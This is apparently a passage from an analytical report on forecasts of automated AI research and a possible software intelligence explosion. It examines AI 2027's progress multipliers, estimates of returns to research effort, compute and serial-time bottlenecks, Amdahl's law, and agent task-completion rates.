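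As with cumulative production, making cumulative effort grow four times as fast takes more than a fourfold jump in yearly effort. If cumulative effort has been growing steadily at a rate of 0.2 a year, yearly effort must quadruple at once and then grow at 0.8 a year.

In the middle row, too, the total effort needed to reach the ceiling is not fixed. Without the surge, cumulative effort would rise 20-fold over 15 years. With it, cumulative effort rises about 120-fold in six years before the technology reaches the same ceiling. When researchers work faster, outside progress has less time to help them, so they have to do more of the work themselves. In the bottom row, by contrast, cumulative effort rises 20-fold with or without the surge.

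### Human-only years and the progress multiplier

AI forecasters have similarly converted an amount of research into a number of calendar years. The best-known example is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It covers progress in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take a fixed number of human researchers with fixed hardware and no help from AI. They then divided these "human-only" years by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress.

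A human-only year is a unit of research effort, equal to the work that a particular group of people would do in a year. The table gives the median estimates.

| Step | Human-only years | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI that matches the best coders to one that matches the best AI researchers | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
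| From there to an AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The first row excludes a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the step would take no time.

Dividing 19 years by the starting multiplier of 25 gives 0.76 years, but the multiplier rises during the step. If it rises exponentially with progress from M₀ to M₁, then Y human-only years take

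(Y/M₀)·(1 − M₀/M₁)/ln(M₁/M₀)

calendar years. For the second step, this is 0.76 × 0.9/2.3, or 0.30 years. The formula also gives 0.16 years for the third step, so most of the forecast follows from a few medians and simple arithmetic. Together, the three steps compress 118 years of human research into about one year.

The 19 years come from a calculation based on cumulative research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take 10 research-years to build an AI equal to a developer's median researcher, and another five to match the best. Cumulative effort would grow 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15 research-years. They defined the next step as a gain in ability twice as large, measured in doublings. Under a power law, cumulative effort must therefore grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 more research-years.

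If the first gain takes 10 research-years instead of five, total research effort must rise from 20 to 80 research-years, so the next step takes 60. Doubling that one guess more than triples the length of the next step. The 80% interval for this step ran from 2.3 to 380 human-only years, and the interval for the last step ran from 2.4 to a million.

The multipliers were also uncertain. For an AI that matches the best researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied separate speed-ups together and got 417, which they considered too high. Two methods that relied mainly on small surveys of AI researchers gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. Both methods included the same estimate of how much would be gained by making every researcher as good as the best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

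### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both this forecast and AI 2027's separate model of when AI would automate coding. The earlier coding model left out diminishing returns to software research, so under its assumptions, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

In the idea production function, permanently doubling research effort speeds up growth only temporarily and puts progress a limited time ahead of its old schedule. If research effort grows at 0.2 a year, that lead is at most ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years. In the old model, the lead from the same doubling would grow every year.

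With median settings, the new model predicted that superhuman coding would arrive about five years later than the old model did. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to smaller effects of automation before superhuman coding, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because it expected less help from early systems. The rest came from changes to other estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments.

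The new model also treats coding separately from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated all the research, the pace depends largely on whether each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved.

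If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten take 26 times as long as the first. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027. The new model, unlike the old one, includes growth in computing power, which can still produce rapid progress in the other simulations.

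Forecasts from the model have since moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a developer's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast progress after automation less likely. It also estimated that AI had been advancing at 70–90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*. That comparison covers the years before full automation, so we can't use it to test the conversion from human-only years.

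### Returns to research effort

Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r, which equals λ/β. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research inputs doubles software quality 1.5 times, an increase of 2.8-fold. After full automation, better software also increases the number or ability of the researchers, so effort S becomes proportional to software quality A. Putting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of A proportional to

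A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this outcome as potentially hyperbolic growth, which is faster than any exponential. If r is below 1, problems get harder more quickly than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and progress by the fall in computing power needed for training. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7–2.1 for computer vision, 0.4–2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 1.1–3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

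They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's computing power and staff. With steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They used growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power two thirds of the weight. This implies

r ≈ 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The result is just below the threshold. It would be higher if outside research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's inputs, also contributed to the gains. But Ho and Whitfill calculated that all their estimates could fall below 1 if research needs growing computing power as well as labour.

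Chan and colleagues calculated the effect of the higher estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three areas. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and work that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

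This holds only if r stays at its estimated level and nothing else slows research down. With r constant, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into the first 19 months. That is impossible, so r must fall, and Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. The calculation reaches tenfold speed only two months before it breaks down, so even a modest earlier fall in r would noticeably delay tenfold speed.

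The 17-month estimate also depends on λ itself, not only on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that their data could not estimate the individual exponents precisely, and hoped that the ratio was more reliable. But the rate of acceleration depends on λ − β, not on the ratio alone. With the same r of about 1.39 and a λ of 0.6, β is 0.43, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and reaching tenfold speed takes about three years.

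### A ceiling on software progress

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden and published by the research organisation Forethought, uses a model in which r falls as software improves. The model begins when an AI developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power then stays constant, and three quantities determine what happens next.

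The initial speed-up has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. Research labour rises 900-fold at this point, so even a 32-fold speed-up would imply strongly diminishing returns. The median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought put the distance to a ceiling on software efficiency at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

The initial speed-up and r are treated separately because they affect the length of a paradigm differently, as a jump in research effort does compared with faster growth in effort. A large initial speed-up shortens every later step in the same proportion, whereas a high r makes each step shorter than the one before until returns decline.

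In the model, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates only until then and slows over the rest. Progress can therefore accelerate after automation even as the paradigm nears exhaustion, and the acceleration makes exhaustion come sooner.

Forethought put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. For compression into less than four months, the chances were about 40% and 10%. These are years of overall progress at the recent rate, and the model attributes half of that progress to software and half to computing power. The model holds computing power constant, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress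 at the usual rate.

Forethought reached its median r of 1.2 by applying a series of judgements to an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. It doubled that estimate because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It lowered the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to design new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns would decline before full automation arrived. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

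The ceiling is even more uncertain. Forethought guessed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. It estimated that software could become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than the brain, for example through better data and learning methods free from biological constraints. No one has observed gains of this size in AI training, so historical data cannot confirm the range.

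This ceiling applies to AI software in general, and a single paradigm could run out much sooner. Forethought did not model that, or the possibility that AI would discover a radically better approach. If the current paradigm had three years of progress left at the recent pace, a rough reading of Forethought's odds would give it about a 60% chance of running out within a year of full automation. That is probably too high, because returns would fall faster near the paradigm's own limit than the model assumes.

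### Yearly trends and growing inputs

All these forecasts measure progress in years at a recent pace, as if AI followed a Moore-type law. Developers set that pace while hiring quickly and buying far more computing power, so a "year of progress" represents an amount of research as well as a length of time, and that amount has been growing.

METR, for instance, assumed that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year at the start of 2026. Its model also assumes that research staff doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029. If inputs instead stayed at their 2026 level and automation went no further, a Moore-type law would predict a 3,125-fold improvement over five years. The idea production function with a β of 0.5 (METR's range is 0.3 to 1) would predict only about a 25-fold improvement. Both formulas fit a past in which efficiency and inputs grew steadily, as Sahal's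 identity implies.

The same problem affects the estimates of r. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs assumes that the inputs caused all the improvement. If half of it would have come with time anyway, as in the middle row of the earlier example, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.6 to 0.95, and automated research would no longer accelerate by itself. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that some apparent software gains may have depended on the rapid growth of computing power, in which case r would be lower once that growth slowed or stopped.

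METR considered hindcasting, which here means testing its model on data from before 2026, but judged this probably infeasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

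## What extra AI research labour may fail to speed up

Forecasts that automation will shorten a paradigm assume that more research labour speeds up progress, even if a low λ weakens the effect. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and some steps take months regardless of how many people work on them. Automated systems may also be unable to do some parts of the job. If these constraints limit progress, even a huge increase in automated research labour might shorten the current AI paradigm only modestly.

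### Computing power for experiments

To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train models with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

If a developer multiplied its researchers by ten and kept the same computers, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. The effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. A standard formula relates research output Q to labour L and computing power X:

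Q = (½·L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is close to zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so extra researchers without extra computers achieve nothing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of L and X. In the table, L and X both start at 1 and only labour increases.

| σ | Output after a 100-fold increase in labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
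|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, for leading AI developers. They based it on changes in the relative prices of the two. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so automated research could accelerate without more computing power. In a second model, which accounted for the growing computing needs of experiments near the size of the best models, σ was about zero, so extra labour could hardly make up for a lack of computing power.

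The difference comes from how the models measure computing power. Suppose that a developer's computing power per researcher grows tenfold over a few years, and the training run for its best AI model also grows tenfold. Each researcher then has ten times as much computing power measured in chips, but can run only the same number of experiments at a fixed fraction of the best model's size. Counting chips suggests that developers replaced labour with cheaper computing power, while counting experiments suggests that every researcher needs a fixed number of them.

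More efficient software does not solve this problem by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that it makes experiments and frontier training more efficient by the same factor, so the best models stay just as far ahead of what each researcher can test.

Nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the frontier. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think that further research could improve these extrapolations. But some ideas help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they use little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for initial training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that amounts to about 8-fold and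 almost 100-fold. Someone who tested ideas only on small models could therefore have badly underestimated the best ones.

Better judgement might get more out of each experiment. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post about the AI 2027 forecast, guessed that AI could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same computing power by choosing them better and carrying them out perfectly. The reader supposed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as effectively as the median one, and extended that gap far beyond the human range. If this guess is even roughly right, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress much less than it limits the number of experiments.

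Automated researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued this use at customer prices and found a similar growth rate. No developer can sustain this growth for long with a fixed number of chips.

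OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers therefore seem to find losing computing power harder than losing the same percentage of colleagues. However, the question was hypothetical, and answers about moderate cuts today don't show what would happen if labour grew 1,000-fold.

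Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either achieved little but doubling both doubled the rate of progress, σ would be low.

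### Serial time

Even if any number of researchers could work together perfectly, some steps would still take a fixed amount of time. The most important of these in AI research appears to be training a new model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Suppose a paradigm has ten generations of models left, and each takes 15 months of research followed by a three-month training run. The paradigm then lasts another 15 years. If automation makes the research 100 times faster but leaves the training runs unchanged, each generation takes 3.15 months, and the paradigm lasts 2.6 years. Infinitely fast research would reduce this only to 2.5 years. Some of the remaining progress would then depend on the passage of time, as in the wartime cost data, though for a different reason.

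Developers have several ways around this limit. They can repeatedly improve a model through post-training, which follows the long initial run and doesn't require repeating it. They can also make training more efficient, so a new model reaches a given level of ability sooner. If each run in the example took half as long as the one before, all ten would take only about six months. But a developer might instead use the extra efficiency to train a better model in the same three months.

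Researchers could also save up improvements while a model trains and add them all to the next one. If this made each step twice as large, the paradigm would need five more generations instead of ten, and the training runs would take 15 months in total. Another reader of the post on AI 2027 suggested that an AI could avoid slow methods by making its discoveries on small, quickly trained models and finishing with one or two large runs. That would work only if the discoveries carried over to large models. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the need for serial time limits progress, and considered it unclear how much the workarounds could help.

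Chips and data centres take longer to build. Chan and colleagues say that manufacturing and construction cycles last years, which is one reason they expect any sudden acceleration to come from software. AI already helps to design chips, and robots could eventually speed up their production. Until then, a research surge lasting a year or two would have to rely mostly on computers that developers already have or have ordered. If experiments need a growing amount of computing power, the time needed to build chips and data centres would therefore slow software research too.

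A shortage of data can cause a similar delay. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check the results. Automated AI researchers can also test many of their own changes this way. In biology, progress may depend on slower laboratory experiments, so a surge in AI research could improve some abilities long before others.

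### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If 10% of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster, even if the other 90% takes no time. METR's model of research automation has the same limit.

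The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, a team might make up for a shortage of one kind with more of another, for instance by running many extra experiments when it has few people who can choose good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula for this case. With unlimited computing power, the greatest possible increase in research capacity is

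(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − τ))

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and τ, which must be below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As τ approaches zero, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work left to people | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Limit with no substitution | Limit if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
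| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |

Moderate substitution raises the limit from 10 to 100 when people still do a tenth of the work. Without a good estimate of τ, the share of tasks left to people is a poor guide to how fast research could become.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies the argument to the progress multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which eventually reach 2,000. With no substitution between activities, a multiplier that high requires that no more than 0.05% of the work stay at human speed. The post lists many activities besides designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, managing training runs and evaluating safety. In one of its examples, AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI does not help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work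 stays at human speed, and progress can become at most 100 times faster.

A commenter replied that the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the whole job at least as well as the best person, and much faster. If it worked 30 times as fast on the last ten activities too, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. The author accepted that the objection to the later multipliers came mainly from misunderstanding how broad the milestones were. The remaining disagreement was about how long it would take to build such a system. Until then, even a huge number of fast systems with poor judgement might choose experiments badly, so people would have to choose them.

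The limit that Amdahl's law places on the speed-up rises as AI takes over more tasks, so the law is most relevant while automation is partial. If the share of work left to people fell from 10% to 1.25% over three years, the limit would rise from 10-fold to 80-fold, even without substitution. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. They add that no data show which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

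### How much research agents already do

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

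If these rates applied to all research, and if agents' successes took no staff time, the 46% rate would limit research to about 1.9 times its usual speed. The limit would be 4.8 times for work consisting only of monitoring and 1.3 times for work on serving code. A project with equal amounts of both would have a limit of 2.1 times, much closer to the lower figure.

The real speed-up could be higher or lower. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates do not cover work they kept for themselves. They also had to check results and deal with failures. But an agent that fails to finish a task alone can still save a person time. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so the increase may not come only from better agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI also described people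 as still central to AI development.

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that differ depending on what the company counted. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. But by August, AI completed only 26% of research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. People evidently no longer spend most of their effort writing code. The 26% share was up from 1% in March, however, so a limit based on it may already be out of date.

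Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether such help is enough to make progress accelerate by itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Making training algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assumed an r of 1, so acceleration can sustain itself only if that increase also makes research at least 2.7 times as productive, a gain of about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which makes research only about 1.8 times as productive over 6.5 points. They consider the estimate very rough and think the gain per point has recently been rising.

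### Refining the current paradigm or finding its successor

Automated researchers can refine the current approach to AI or look for a different one. Refining the current approach exhausts it sooner by using up the remaining improvements. Looking for a successor shortens any gap between the end of one paradigm and the start of the next, without bringing that end closer.

Suppose 90 people refine a paradigm that would last another 15 years at their pace, while 10 others look for a successor and would need 20 years to find one. The table shows the effect of making one or both groups ten times larger, assuming λ is 1 and nobody changes groups.

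| Group multiplied by ten | Current paradigm exhausted | Successor ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| Both | 1.5 years | 2 years | 0.5 years |
| Refinement only | 1.5 years | 20 years | 18.5 years |
| Search only | 15 years | 2 years | None |

The 18.5-year gap is unrealistic because the 90 people would have little reason to keep refining an exhausted paradigm. If they joined the other ten, all 100 could finish the search in another 1.9 years. If the automated researchers could also search, it would take only a few months. A long gap is therefore likely only if automated research is much better at refinement than at search and adding people does little to speed up the search.

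Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect the first of these. They think that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making an existing model run more efficiently, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. This could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%. However much that process improves, the total can never fall by more than half of its original level. Individual processes can also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

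Progress would then stall, and on a performance curve this would look like exhaustion, even though researchers might have barely begun to improve the other process. More of the kind of effort that AI can supply would not restart progress. To apply the effort-budget hypothesis here, a forecaster would need a separate budget for each kind of work.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, studied how automated researchers search when they can try anything from minor adjustments to new architectures. They built a system that turned AI-generated ideas into code, ran the experiments and returned the results so that the AI could propose better ideas. The AI had two tasks: to reduce the training time of a small language model, and to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematical problems. Each round tested 50 or 80 ideas.

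| Task | Starting method | Best automated result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train a small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy on mathematical problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The automated search beat the best student in a graduate class on the mathematics task, but on the training task it was far behind the human record, which many people had worked to improve. Its best mathematics result came early, from a simplified training method with carefully tuned settings. Of the three AI models that generated ideas, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ones as the rounds continued, while the other two soon levelled off.

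Si and colleagues also trained a model to produce ideas that scored well. Its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it learned to repeat a few simple changes. In Muth's search model, this amounts to drawing repeatedly from a small part of the population of possible methods. More such researchers would mostly duplicate one another's work, so λ would be low, and they would be unlikely to find a successor paradigm.

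The experiment used models from 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, so its evidence on the limits of automated research is dated. Chan and colleagues report that newer systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that AI can sometimes predict better than people which research ideas will work. Good predictions would help most in the search for a successor paradigm, where testing each idea is expensive.

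Newer tests use questions without known answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper it has not seen. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The first trial covered two papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of 15 open scientific problems. Each agent receives an existing paper with its code and data. A separate AI then grades whether the agent's work meets a scientist's conditions for success and whether it was carried out in a way that makes it credible.

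These are better tests of research ability than tasks with a known solution, but in both cases people have already chosen the question. An agent could do well on them without ever concluding that a whole approach was nearing its limits, or knowing where to look for another.

Limited computing power may also favour refining the current paradigm over replacing it. Researchers can often test a small improvement on a small model, whereas a new architecture might show its advantage only in large experiments, as the transformer did. If developers gained millions of automated researchers but few extra chips, they could probably test many more refinements, but not many more possible successors at large scale. They could then run out of improvements to the current paradigm sooner without finding its replacement much earlier.
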